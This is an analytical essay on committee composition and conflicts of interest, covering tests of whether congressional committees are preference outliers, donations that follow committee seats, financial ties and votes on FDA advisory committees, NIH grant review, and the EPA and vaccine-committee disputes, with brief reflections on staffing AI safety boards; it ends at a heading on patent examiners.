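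In *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?*, Krehbiel (1990) used conventional tests on members' interest-group ratings to see whether standing committees in the four Congresses from 1979 to 1987 were more extreme than their chamber, and whether their members were more alike. With few exceptions, he could not confidently reject the hypothesis that a committee had the same preferences as its chamber. He considered this hard to reconcile with theories like Weingast and Marshall's, but broadly consistent with the informational theory he had developed with Gilligan, in which a chamber wants specialists whose reports it can believe.

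A committee can differ noticeably from its chamber even when a test finds no significant difference, especially if the committee is small. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30, the difference must be about 9 points to be statistically significant for a committee of 40, and about 20 points for a committee of nine.

### The random-committee test

Tim Groseclose proposed a different test in 1994. Conventional tests compare averages and assume that these follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for small committees. The median, the rating of the member in the middle, is also more relevant when a committee decides by majority vote. Espino and Franz (2003), in *Re-Testing Committee Composition Hypotheses for the U.S. Congress*, repeated his analysis and describe the procedure:

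1. Choose a committee and an interest group whose ratings are relevant to its work.
2. Find the median rating of the committee's members.
3. Draw the same number of members at random from the whole chamber, without picking anyone twice, and record their median rating.
4. Repeat the draw 20,000 times.
5. Count the share of random committees whose median is at least as extreme as the real one. If the share is below 5%, chance is an unlikely explanation.

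Suppose a chamber has 11 members, rated 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, so its median is 50. A committee of three has members rated 70, 80 and 100, so its median is 80. A committee of three has a median of 80 or more if at least two of its members are rated 80, 90 or 100. This is true of 25 of the 165 possible committees, or 15%, so a lottery could easily have produced a median that high.

With so few members, no committee can count as an outlier at the 5% level. Even the most extreme one possible, with members rated 80, 90 and 100, has a median of 90, and nine of the 165 possible committees (5.5%) have a median that high.

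An extreme median is stronger evidence of non-random selection in a larger committee, because it is less likely to occur by chance. In a chamber of 101 members, with one at each whole-number rating from 0 to 100, about 10% of random committees of nine would have a median of 70 or higher. For committees of 41, the figure is below 0.1%.

Groseclose applied the test to ten committees of the 1985 House, using 21 combinations of committee and interest group. Espino and Franz reproduced almost all of his results. They then repeated the draws keeping each party's actual number of seats, because a random draw sometimes gives the minority party control of a committee, which the House would never do. The minority party gained control in 12% of draws for 1985 and would have done so in 39% for the more evenly divided House of 1997. The table gives six of the 21 combinations.

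| Committee | Source of ratings | Random committees at least as extreme | The same, with party seats fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | American Security Council | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Appropriations | US Chamber of Commerce | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Foreign Affairs | American Security Council | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| Education and Labor | AFL-CIO, a trade union federation | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Agriculture | National Farmers Union | 28.6% | 32.2% |
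| Interior | League of Conservation Voters | 53.8% | 69.8% |

Only two of the 21 combinations fell below 5% in the unrestricted test, and chance alone would produce about one. Four did when party seats were fixed. Espino and Franz conclude that the restriction makes no significant difference and that the data do not support the outlier theory. This seems fair for committees in general, but the restriction did turn two borderline committees into outliers, so the choice of random draw can affect the result. They also warn against adding too many restrictions, since with enough of them the simulation would reproduce the real committee.

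Armed Services stands out in every version, seemingly because of its Democrats. Their median was more favourable to defence than that of virtually all random groups of House Democrats, whereas the committee's Republicans were typical of their party. Democrats held the majority, which on its own might have suggested the opposite lean.

Groseclose also tested whether committees were closer to the chamber's median than chance would produce, as they should be if the chamber deliberately kept them representative. None of the 21 combinations showed this at the 5% level. The results therefore give little support to either theory, since most committees looked roughly as they would if their members had been chosen at random.

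Espino and Franz found that Groseclose had entered the median rating of Republicans on the Interior Committee as 70 when it was 7. Correcting the error changed the result of one test for those Republicans from 1.0, which shows no sign of an outlier, to 0.024, which indicates a significant one.

### Why the choice of measure changes the answer

Weingast and Marshall report that members from farming districts dominate the agriculture committees, yet more than a quarter of randomly drawn committees had ratings from a farmers' organisation at least as extreme as the Agriculture Committee's. Both findings can be correct, because the first describes members' districts and the second describes how members voted on a few bills.

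Richard Hall and Bernard Grofman replied to Krehbiel in 1990 that committee bias is conditional, so researchers should look for it on the issues a committee controls rather than in general ratings. They also pointed out that votes in the full chamber can hide the bias if other members defer to the committee. Suppose members of a farm committee support all ten farm bills, while other members privately favour only five but vote for nine because they defer to the committee. The real gap in support is 50 percentage points, but the gap in ratings is 10.

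The votes that groups choose for their ratings can also hide differences between members. If a group picks only close votes that separate its friends from its opponents, mild and passionate supporters will both score near 100, and a committee of passionate supporters will look ordinary. Scores also vary by chance, so a member who sides with a group half the time in the long run will often score 40 or 60 on a list of 20 votes. *Comparing Committee and Floor Preferences* (Snyder and Londregan 1995) allowed for measurement error and found more outliers than studies that had ignored it.

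In 1997, Scott Adler and John Lapinski compared members' districts instead of their votes. District characteristics, such as the number of farm workers, don't depend on which bills reach the floor or on how much members defer to a committee's proposals. Adler later applied this approach in *Constituency Characteristics and the "Guardian" Model of Appropriations Subcommittees, 1959-1998*. Using random draws like Groseclose's, he found that several appropriations subcommittees contained members whose districts had an unusually high need for the benefits those subcommittees controlled.

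District data have their own weakness. They measure a member's reason to favour a policy rather than how the member votes, and a member from a farming district may still oppose farm subsidies. *The Effects of Measurement and Methods Decisions on Committee Preference Outlier Results* (2008) applies several statistical methods to ratings chosen to match each committee's subject. Differences in how preferences were measured explained most of the earlier disagreement. With the matched ratings, every committee that the conditional version of the theory predicted would be an outlier leaned in that direction. This supports Hall and Grofman more than it supports the claim that committees are generally biased or the claim that they are generally representative.

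A committee can also attract the most committed members of both parties, in which case its median may stay near the centre while its debates become much more hostile. A random-committee test based on medians would miss this, but a comparison of how widely members' views are spread could detect it. In *The Partisanship of House Committees and Member Self-Selection*, Ryan measured how often votes inside House committees split along party lines between 1995 and 2017. Members from strongly partisan districts tended to sit on the more partisan committees, and members from moderate districts on the more cooperative ones. Members were more likely to leave a committee that suited their district badly.

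*Outlying committees in the statehouse*, a study of state legislatures, points out that most of this evidence concerns a single chamber, the US House. The share of outliers found there may not be typical of committees elsewhere.

### What committee seats do to donations

Legislators with an interest in a subject may seek seats on the committee that oversees it, but interested groups also seek out whoever gets the seats. When Sam Liccardo first ran for the House in 2024, finance, insurance and real estate supplied 13% of the money he received from political action committees, through which companies and other groups donate. OpenSecrets (2025), which tracks political donations, reports that this share rose to 57% in the first three months of 2025, after he joined the committee that oversees those industries. Citigroup, which gave nothing to his first campaign, gave $1,000 to his next one.

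A single case can't show that the committee seat caused the change, since winning office attracts donors anyway. Broad comparisons also have trouble showing cause. Michael Munger's 1984 study, which Weingast and Marshall cite, found that a firm was 34 percentage points more likely to donate to a legislator on a committee that affected it. But the firm may have supported that legislator long before the committee appointment, perhaps because its factory was in the district.

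Powell and Grimmer (2016), in *Money in Exile*, avoided the problem of self-selection by studying members who lost their committee seats involuntarily. A party that does badly in an election gets fewer places on each committee. Because its defeated members are spread unevenly across committees, some committees have more returning members than places, and the party must remove a few of them. These members keep their districts and their opinions but lose their influence over the committee's subject. Industries that the committee oversaw cut their donations to the removed members and gave instead to new committee members from the opposite party. The donors therefore seem to have been paying for access to whoever held the seat rather than supporting a political ally.

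*How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2018) extended this work to US state legislatures between 1988 and 2014, with more than 440,000 observations of candidates and committees. It used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time. Suppose donations to one legislator rise from $10,000 to $18,000 after she joins a committee, while donations to similar colleagues rise from $10,000 to $13,000. The estimated effect of the seat is $5,000, assuming her donations would otherwise have followed the same trend as theirs.

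In a draft of their paper, Fouirnaies and Hall (2016) report that interest groups gave more to legislators who joined committees relevant to their business, and still more to those who gained the power to assign others to committees. To separate this power from the other advantages of leadership, they studied reforms that moved it from one office to another, and found that contributions shifted to the office that gained it. Legislators who joined the Rules Committee, which decides how bills reach the floor, also attracted more money than those who joined the committees responsible for spending or taxes. In states that introduced term limits, groups stopped courting the people who assigned seats but continued to court committee members, presumably because influence over assignments takes longer to produce benefits.

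These studies show what donors want, but Fouirnaies and Hall note that researchers have rarely found an effect of donations on policy. They cite an experiment by Kalla and Broockman in which members of Congress were more likely to meet with a group when it disclosed that its members were donors. A meeting gives a company a chance to influence a decision, but it doesn't prove that the decision changed. Moreover, 95% of publicly traded American firms never donate to campaigns.

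Parties also select for fundraising ability by expecting committee leaders to raise money. Issue One's *Another Look at the Price of Power* (2025) reports that 39% of the campaign spending of Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, went to her party's organisation for House elections. A member who is good at policy but poor at fundraising would find such a post harder to get or keep, which favours members whom donors already like.

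### From legislators to appointed experts

Expert bodies also depend on people who want to serve, so the evidence on committee requests is relevant to them. A record of everyone who applied or was invited would show whether a lean in the membership arose before selection or during it, which the membership list alone cannot show.

In the donation studies, donors gave more to legislators who gained a seat. Companies may likewise offer an expert consulting work or a research grant because the expert has joined a board. A tie that began after the appointment can't have caused the expert to apply, although it may still affect later decisions. A study of self-selection should therefore count only ties that existed before the appointment. Donors also showed great interest in legislators who assigned seats, so it would be sensible to examine the ties of the officials who appoint a board as well as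 those of its members.

Measuring experts' views is much harder. Members of the House cast hundreds of recorded votes on the same bills, whereas two AI researchers may never have publicly judged the same model. Their published opinions are a poor substitute, because researchers choose what to write about and company employees may need permission to publish. A researcher could instead count experts' jobs, grants and shareholdings, as Adler and Lapinski counted the characteristics of districts. State legislators tend to sit on committees related to their own occupations even after accounting for what their districts want, so a person's career can matter independently of voters. But counting ties has the same weakness as counting farm workers, since a former employee may have left a company because of serious objections to it.

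A legislature also provides a comparison group, because everyone who could have received a committee seat is already a member of the chamber. For an expert board, a researcher must first decide who was qualified, and that decision can determine whether the board looks representative. If the list includes only people who have trained a frontier model, almost everyone on it will have worked for a frontier company, and a board made up entirely of former employees will look representative. The same board may look like an extreme outlier if the list also includes academics who study the social effects of AI.

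Bias is also easier to justify on a legislative committee than on an expert body. Voters in a farming district expect their representative to defend farmers, so a committee of farm-district members that favours farmers may be doing what voters elected them to do, and the full chamber can vote it down if it goes too far. An expert has no constituency to represent, so a safety board that favoured its members' former employers would be failing at its job, and the officials who receive its advice often know too little to overrule it.

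## Votes and ties on expert advisory committees

Few expert bodies publish both their members' votes and their members' ties to companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold, publishes much of this information for its advisory committees. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes about 30 committees of outside specialists, who meet in public to discuss a product and often vote on whether the FDA should approve it. Before each meeting, members report their financial interests, and the FDA decides whether anyone must withdraw. It may grant a waiver to a member with a financial conflict if the committee needs their expertise, but it must publish the waiver. Researchers can therefore study how ties affect decisions, as well as who gets a seat.

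The votes are only advice, but the FDA usually follows them. Joseph Daval found that the agency's action matched the committee's recommendation in 262 of 298 cases (88%) from 2010 to 2021, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). The agency follows negative votes less often. AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* reports Daval's finding that it declined to approve only 67% of drugs after a negative vote. A committee that is too generous to companies therefore probably does more harm than one that is too strict, since the FDA more often overrules the strict one.

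### Would removing members with ties change the verdict?

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant declared a tie to a company that the discussion could affect. Overall, 28% of voting participants had a tie, counting each person once per meeting. The most common ties were consulting work and investments. Members recused themselves in only 1% of their appearances.

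Lurie and colleagues could analyse a yes-or-no vote at 76 meetings about a specific product. They recounted the votes without anyone who had a tie to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) or one of its competitors. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and stayed the same at four, but the verdict did not change at any meeting.

The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the margin is measured in votes and many committees supported the drug unanimously. If a committee backs a drug 13 to 0 and three of its members have ties, excluding those three cuts the margin from 13 to 10, even though nobody disagreed.

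Lurie and colleagues therefore also compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, where everyone had seen the same evidence. They left out unanimous votes and combined the remaining meetings into one figure for each type of tie.

| Tie to | Meetings | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to members without such a tie | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
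| A competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| Either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

A figure of 1.10 means that if 60% of members without ties vote for a drug, 66% of members with ties do. As a check, the researchers simulated the votes of members with ties 100,000 times, giving each the same chance of voting yes as the untied members of the same committee. For ties to competitors, the simulation predicted 29.5 favourable votes, with a likely range of 23.5 to 34.5, but the actual number was 36. For ties to the sponsor, and for all ties together, the actual votes were within the range expected by chance.

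The result for competitors is odd, because someone who earns money from a rival company has a reason to vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues offer three explanations. There were too few meetings to say much about sponsor ties. The FDA may have already screened out the people with the strongest sponsor ties. Or a tie to any drug company may be a sign of general sympathy for the industry. In that case, the tie doesn't cause the vote, and banning payments wouldn't change how these people vote.

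A well-known meeting in 2005 had a different result. The committee considered whether three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors were too dangerous to stay on the market. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the first group's votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. The meeting was outside Lurie and colleagues' sample, both because it took place after the period they studied and because the FDA did not classify it as a meeting about a specific product. It shows that ties can decide a vote, but it is a poor guide to how often they do, because it became famous for its result.

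All these figures rely on what members declared, and the FDA refused a request for the underlying forms. The agency's 2002 disclosure policy made members' statements much more detailed but did not require them to name the competitor a member had a tie to. The share of statements that included the name fell from 54% to 1%. An outsider could then learn that a member had a tie to some competitor, but not whether that company sold the drug's main rival.

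### Ties to one company

Pham-Kanter's larger study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), separated kinds of tie that Lurie and colleagues had combined. She analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. Her results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) for members with a tie with the odds for members without one. The last column of the table converts these ratios into percentages for a question on which members without ties split evenly.

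| Member's financial interest | Odds ratio | *p*-value | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 50% |
| In the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| In the sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if ties were unrelated to votes. Pham-Kanter concludes that members with an exclusive tie favour the sponsor, while members with ties to several companies do not. She gave similar figures at the symposium that AJMC covered, saying that a financial tie to the sponsor may raise the chance of a favourable vote by 10 percentage points, and that a seat on one of its boards or an ownership stake raises it from 50% to 85%.

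Her evidence is stronger for advisory boards than for exclusive ties in general. A rough calculation from the published figures shows that the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance (*p* of about 0.4), so members with several ties may have a weaker version of the same bias. The gap between board members and members with several ties is too large to be easily explained by chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the board figure runs from about 1.6 to 15, which would put the chance of a favourable vote between 62% and 94%.

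There are good reasons to expect exclusive ties to matter most. If one maker of heart drugs fails, an adviser to it and four competitors may even gain through the other four, while an adviser to that company alone has no offsetting gain. A specialist with ties to many companies may also be in enough demand that no single client has much power over them. A seat on a company's advisory board usually involves repeated meetings with its staff, and Kwak lists this kind of relationship as a channel of cultural capture.

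However, companies choose their advisers, and a company with a new drug will probably approach doctors who already think well of it. Those doctors might have voted yes without the advisory seat or the fee, and no study of votes can rule this out, because nobody assigns ties at random. This matters little to whoever appoints the committee, since an adviser to the sponsor is likely to favour the sponsor either way. It matters more for a rule requiring experts to give up their ties before they serve, because experts whose ties only reflect an existing opinion will still hold that opinion afterwards.

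Relias Media quotes Pham-Kanter's warning that judging members by "a simple tally of financial ties" would exclude good members along with bad ones. Such a tally would rate a member with small contracts from four competitors as four times as compromised as a member who advises only the sponsor, but her data suggest that the sponsor's adviser is the more compromised of the two.

### Why a biased member may not change the result

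The two studies are compatible, because a committee's verdict depends on one member's vote only when the others are evenly split. The median meeting in Lurie and colleagues' sample had nine committee members and four voting consultants. Suppose the 13 voters at such a meeting vote independently on a drug, and each one without a tie is equally likely to vote yes or no.

| Members with ties to the sponsor | Chance that a majority votes yes |
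|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One, who votes yes 60% of the time | 52% |
| Three, who each vote yes 60% of the time | 57% |
| One adviser to the sponsor, who votes yes 85% of the time | 58% |
| Three advisers to the sponsor, who each vote yes 85% of the time | 73% |

A member's tie matters most when the question is evenly balanced. If members without ties each had a 70% chance of voting yes, one member with an ordinary exclusive tie would raise the chance of a majority by less than one percentage point. In Lurie and colleagues' sample, 23% of voting participants at meetings on specific products had any tie, or about three people out of 13, and only about a fifth of ties were to the sponsor. A typical committee would therefore have had fewer than one member with a sponsor tie, so it isn't surprising that removing such members never changed a verdict in 76 meetings.

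The calculation leaves out persuasion. An adviser who knows the drug well may convince colleagues who have no ties, and removing the adviser's vote afterwards would not undo that. To look for such an effect, Lurie and colleagues checked whether committees with a larger share of tied members were more favourable to drugs. They found no relationship, though 76 meetings were too few to reveal a small one. Discussion may well matter more than the vote count. Sean Tunis, a former official at the FDA and at Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, told the same symposium that some people want to abolish voting because the real value of a meeting is its analysis of the evidence.

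One member with a conflict of interest has more influence on a small committee. If the other members are each equally likely to vote yes or no, one member's vote is decisive half the time on a panel of three, compared with 23% of the time on a committee of 13. On the panel of three, a member who advises the sponsor and votes yes 85% of the time would raise the chance of a yes majority from 50% to about 68%. AI bodies that work in small teams would be less protected against a conflicted member than the FDA's committees.

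### Whether members with ties know more

Members with ties may vote differently because they know more. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, tried to test this by comparing votes with two outside standards, the FDA's final decision and the stock market's reaction. They used the data from an earlier report by their institute, which covered 416 drug evaluations and more than 5,700 votes and had found no statistically significant difference between members with and without conflicts. Members with conflicts were around 40% less likely than others to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. Committees that included such members also surprised investors less often, making up 55% of the sample but only 42% of the approval recommendations that moved share prices unexpectedly. Golec and Cooper conclude that limits on conflicted members may make committees worse.

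Neither the FDA's decisions nor investors' reactions show whether a committee's vote was right. The FDA usually follows its committees, so its decisions partly depend on the votes they are supposed to check. Looking only at drugs that the FDA approved is an even bigger problem, because a member who voted yes to every drug would never disagree with an approval. Low disagreement could therefore reflect either good judgement or a bias toward approval. Golec and Cooper report that conflicts of interest were associated with, if anything, slightly fewer recommendations to approve, which counts against such a bias. Investors try to predict what a committee will do, so if they know that it favours companies, a favourable vote will not surprise them.

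Both sides in this debate also have interests. Lurie's team included staff of Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. The overseers of Golec and Cooper's institute included a lawyer at the drug company Pfizer.

*Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) estimates each FDA committee member's skill and bias from the voting record. Such a model can treat expertise and financial ties as related, but its results depend on assumptions about how members decide how to vote.

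### Grant reviewers who are both informed and biased

The clearest measurement of the trade-off between knowledge and independence comes from science funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has committees of scientists judge research grant applications, and some applicants work on the same subjects as the reviewers. Researchers can later check the quality of these decisions against the work that applicants publish, which is not possible for most votes on drugs.

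Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased in their favour. The benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, meaning that they equal or slightly exceed it, so seeking out impartial reviewers might lower the quality of NIH-supported research. Her working paper, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, made the slightly stronger claim that the benefits "tend to dominate".

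It is hard to tell whether a reviewer favours a project because it is close to their own work or because they know it is good. Li treats an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer has cited the applicant's work. Each committee has permanent and temporary members, and she compares applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. Her online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* checks that these groups are alike. Among applicants cited by two reviewers, for instance, the distribution of quality is statistically similar whether both reviewers are permanent, both are temporary or there is one of each. Permanent members may have more influence, and if the applicants they have cited are more successful, a difference in average quality can't be the reason.

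Bias raises the chances of all applicants close to a reviewer, good and poor, while information widens the gap between the good ones and the poor ones. Suppose half of all applications are good. A distant reviewer supports 60% of the good ones and 40% of the poor ones, so 60% of the projects this reviewer supports are good. A close reviewer supports 85% of the good ones and 50% of the poor ones. This reviewer is much more generous, but 63% of the projects they support are good. If the close reviewer became more biased and supported 90% of the good ones and 65% of the poor ones, the figure would fall to 58%, and the distant reviewer would be the better choice. Li's result resembles the 63% case, in which expertise has a small advantage that somewhat more bias would eliminate.

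This agrees with the theory of biased experts, in which an expert's knowledge can justify tolerating a mild bias but not a strong one. But Li studied bias from intellectual closeness, not financial interest, so her result is more relevant to a safety researcher who reviews work from a neighbouring school of thought than to one who holds shares in a company. Bias can also do damage that a single round of decisions does not reveal. In Love's *When the experts are biased*, Li points out that researchers who expect reviewers to be against their field or institution may put less effort into producing good research and applications.

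### The 2007 limit on waivers

Researchers can also study the effects of excluding members with conflicts by looking at rule changes, which affect many committees at once for reasons unrelated to any one member's vote. In 2007 Congress limited how many members with conflicts could serve on FDA committees and how large a conflict the FDA could waive. Supporters of the limits argued that ties to drug companies could lead to the approval of unsafe or ineffective drugs. In 2012 Congress removed the cap on the number of waivers.

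Waivers fell after 2007 and stayed low. GAO cites two studies, covering 1997–2011 and 1997–2012, that found a decline in waivers on drug committees and associated the decline since late 2008 with the cap. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but the FDA granted waivers to less than 4% of participants each year between 2015 and 2024. The agency evidently did not need a legal limit to keep waivers low, perhaps because its staff had learned to avoid candidates who would attract criticism.

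The loss of expertise from excluding conflicted members is harder to establish. According to Golec and Cooper, the head of the FDA's drug centre said in 2011 that the near-prohibition on such members had made it difficult to fill vacancies with people experienced in highly technical drug science. This official saw the problem directly, but also had an interest in keeping discretion over appointments. In one case from before the law, a committee examining whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart met without a cardiologist, partly because its only one had a conflict of interest.

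Lurie and colleagues thought that committees could be largely free of conflicts with enough effort, since seven of the 16 they studied had kept the rate of ties to 20% or less. The rate ranged from 10% on the committee for reproductive drugs to 51% on the one for anaesthetics. Effort may explain some of this range, but so may the number of experts without ties in each field. If drug companies employ or fund nearly everyone who studies anaesthetics, that committee can't get its rate as low as the others', however hard its staff search.

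The FDA can also choose not to consult its committees, and then strict membership rules don't protect the public. According to figures Daval presented at the symposium, about half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010 but only 6% did in 2021, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to eight in 2021. The reason is unclear, and nothing in these figures links the decline to the conflict rules.

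The public also can't check how the FDA applies its conflict-of-interest rules. In 2019 the agency withdrew a public guide with ten steps for deciding whether a member had a conflict and could still take part. It had not replaced the guide by March 2026, more than 13 years after a law required new guidance. GAO examined 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers from 2018 to 2025, for which the FDA issued 496 invitations. These led to 15 recusals and one waiver, for a member who owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the FDA treated all the invited members alike.

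### Ties that the rules miss

A rule against one kind of tie leaves the others in place. In April 2025 the head of the FDA announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed, to reduce perceived industry influence and rebuild public trust. These members could not vote, and their role as industry representatives was public.

Committees also include a patient representative and a consumer representative, both of whom vote. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 drug committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies that year. At 11% of meetings, such a group received money from the sponsor of the drug under review.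 Many of the representatives with affiliations were founders, directors or board members of their groups.

Such ties are easy to overlook because the company pays the organisation, not the person. The FDA's disclosure form covers them in a section called "Other Involvements", which makes up about 2% of the form. The agency can authorise a member to take part despite the appearance of a conflict, and does so at 27% of meetings, but it has never published these authorisations. FDA officials told GAO that federal ethics regulations generally prohibit releasing them. Kanter and Mankowitz counted only donations they could find online, so the real numbers are probably higher. They did not test whether these representatives voted differently, and a patient with a serious illness may favour a new drug for reasons unrelated to money.

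Companies can also reach a committee through the members of the public who speak at its meetings. In the study by Lurie and colleagues, 37% of these speakers disclosed a tie, and 89% of those ties were to the sponsor. Sponsors had flown speakers to meetings on 47 occasions. A board that excluded every member with a tie could still hear mostly from people the company had helped to attend.

### Exclusion rules that favour one side

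A conflict-of-interest rule can also change a committee's balance, depending on which ties it counts. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that people the agency funded could not advise it independently. The argument has some force, since a scientist who hopes for another grant may hesitate to criticise the officials who award it. But the rule exempted state, local and tribal governments and set no similar limit on experts paid by regulated companies.

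The effect of excluding agency grant holders depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose that 100 people are qualified, of whom 40 have ties to industry, 40 hold agency grants and 20 have neither. A lottery for nine seats would give people with industry ties a majority about 26% of the time. If the agency excludes grant holders, people with industry ties make up 40 of the remaining 60, and their chance of a majority rises to about 87%, even though no company has gained a new tie and the rule has removed a conflict of interest.

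Courts ended the EPA's ban on grant holders in 2020. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency had failed to explain why it was abandoning its earlier view that grant holders could serve. A federal court in New York had reached a similar conclusion two months before, and the agency decided not to appeal. The decisions were based on the missing explanation, and didn't establish that such a ban would always be unlawful or that the EPA had intended to help industry.

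### The removal of the vaccine committee

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive which vaccines, and its recommendations affect what insurers must cover. Kennedy said conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become "a little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine", according to AJMC's *Conflicts of interest in federal vaccine advisory committees at historic lows*. The removal fitted a wider policy set out in an executive order of May 2025, which, according to American Action Forum's *Federal Advisory Committees*, promised to reduce the influence of special interests on government science.

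Supporters of the dismissal cited members' politics as well as their industry ties. The Federalist's *Vaccine Advisory Committee Dismissed By HHS Had Close Ties To Big Pharma* (2025) pointed to members' links with large drug companies, their donations to Democrats, and the Biden administration's appointment of all of them. A donation to a party is evidence of a political opinion, and treating it as a conflict of interest would let each new government dismiss the experts its predecessor appointed.

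*Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025), published in the medical journal JAMA, counted the conflicts that members declared at 99 voting meetings between 2000 and 2024. The average share of members who reported a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. Most of the conflicts were research support. Since 2016, less than 1% of members at an average meeting reported consulting work, and less than 1% reported shares or royalties.

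| Period | Average share of members reporting any conflict | Average share recusing themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2007 | 27.8% | 0.3% |
| 2008 to 2015 | 13.1% | 0.9% |
| 2016 to 2024 | 6.2% | 2.1% |

Kennedy's claim about conflicts of interest was stronger for the early years than for the committee he dismissed. Meetings since 2016 have averaged 13.6 voting members, so a conflict rate of 6.2% amounts to fewer than one person per meeting, and under the committee's rules that person was already expected to withdraw from decisions on the product concerned. In CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*, Lurie agreed that conflicts of interest are an important issue but denied that they were present at substantial levels.

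According to the JAMA letter, Kennedy said that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts of interest and cited a 2000 congressional report about a single vaccine. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traces the figure to a 2009 audit of forms that members of all the agency's advisory bodies submitted in 2007. When he announced the removal, Kennedy said that 97% of members had omissions on their forms, which may hide conflicts but may also just be boxes left blank.

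The JAMA figures depend on what members declared, so they would miss a concealed tie. They may also overstate the problem, because some of the declared relationships had already ended. Their main limitation is that they cover members' ties but not how members voted. A committee with almost no financial ties could still be too favourable to vaccines if its members shared an unexamined outlook, an example of what Kwak calls cultural capture. To support that claim, Kennedy would have needed evidence about the committee's decisions.

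His replacements then faced a challenge under another rule, the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that a committee's membership be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions performed. The law sets no quotas and allows members to have ties. It applies to the committee as a whole, so an agency could satisfy it by seating committed advocates of opposing sides. A conflict rule, by contrast, applies to each member separately and may leave a committee of people who have no ties and all agree.

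In March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended the appointments of 13 of the 15 new members and all of the new committee's votes, as Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports. The newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, which supported the lawsuit, summarises two of his reasons in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*. Only about six of the 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines, which the committee's charter requires, and the government had replaced the whole committee in roughly two days, without the usual outreach and vetting.

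*The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate*, from Robert Malone's newsletter Malone News, criticizes the ruling, arguing that a single judge overrode the personnel decisions of a cabinet secretary with a mandate for reform. Kennedy had appointed Malone to the committee. Judges on the federal appeals court also had doubts about the ruling, and one said at a hearing that he could not tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

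A government can use a conflict rule to hide a policy change it could have made openly, by appointing new advisers who recommend what it already wanted and whose advice looks independent. Several features of the vaccine case fit this pattern. Kennedy removed far more members than had declared conflicts, including members with no ties, and he chose the replacements quickly and by himself. If conflicts had been his only concern, he could have removed the few members who had them, or enforced recusal more strictly, and filled any empty seats through the normal process.

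None of this proves the new committee's advice was worse. The old and new committees considered different questions at different times, so comparing their votes can't separate bias from a change in the evidence. A better test would give both groups the same vaccine data without telling them who had produced it, or check their recommendations years later against the illness and side effects that followed.

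## Careers between regulators and the industries they regulate

An expert can declare a past consulting fee, but not a job that no company has offered yet. To study the effect of future jobs, researchers wait until officials leave, find out who hired them, and examine the decisions they made in office. This requires records of who made each decision, so much of the evidence comes from a few fields that keep such records, including patents, credit ratings and court cases.

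*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) describes two competing hypotheses. Under "rent seeking", officials go easy on companies that might hire them, whereas under "human capital", they enforce the rules strictly because this builds and displays the skills that employers want, as in Che's model. Which effect dominates should depend on whether companies hire former officials for their skill or for their influence over former colleagues.

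### Patent examiners

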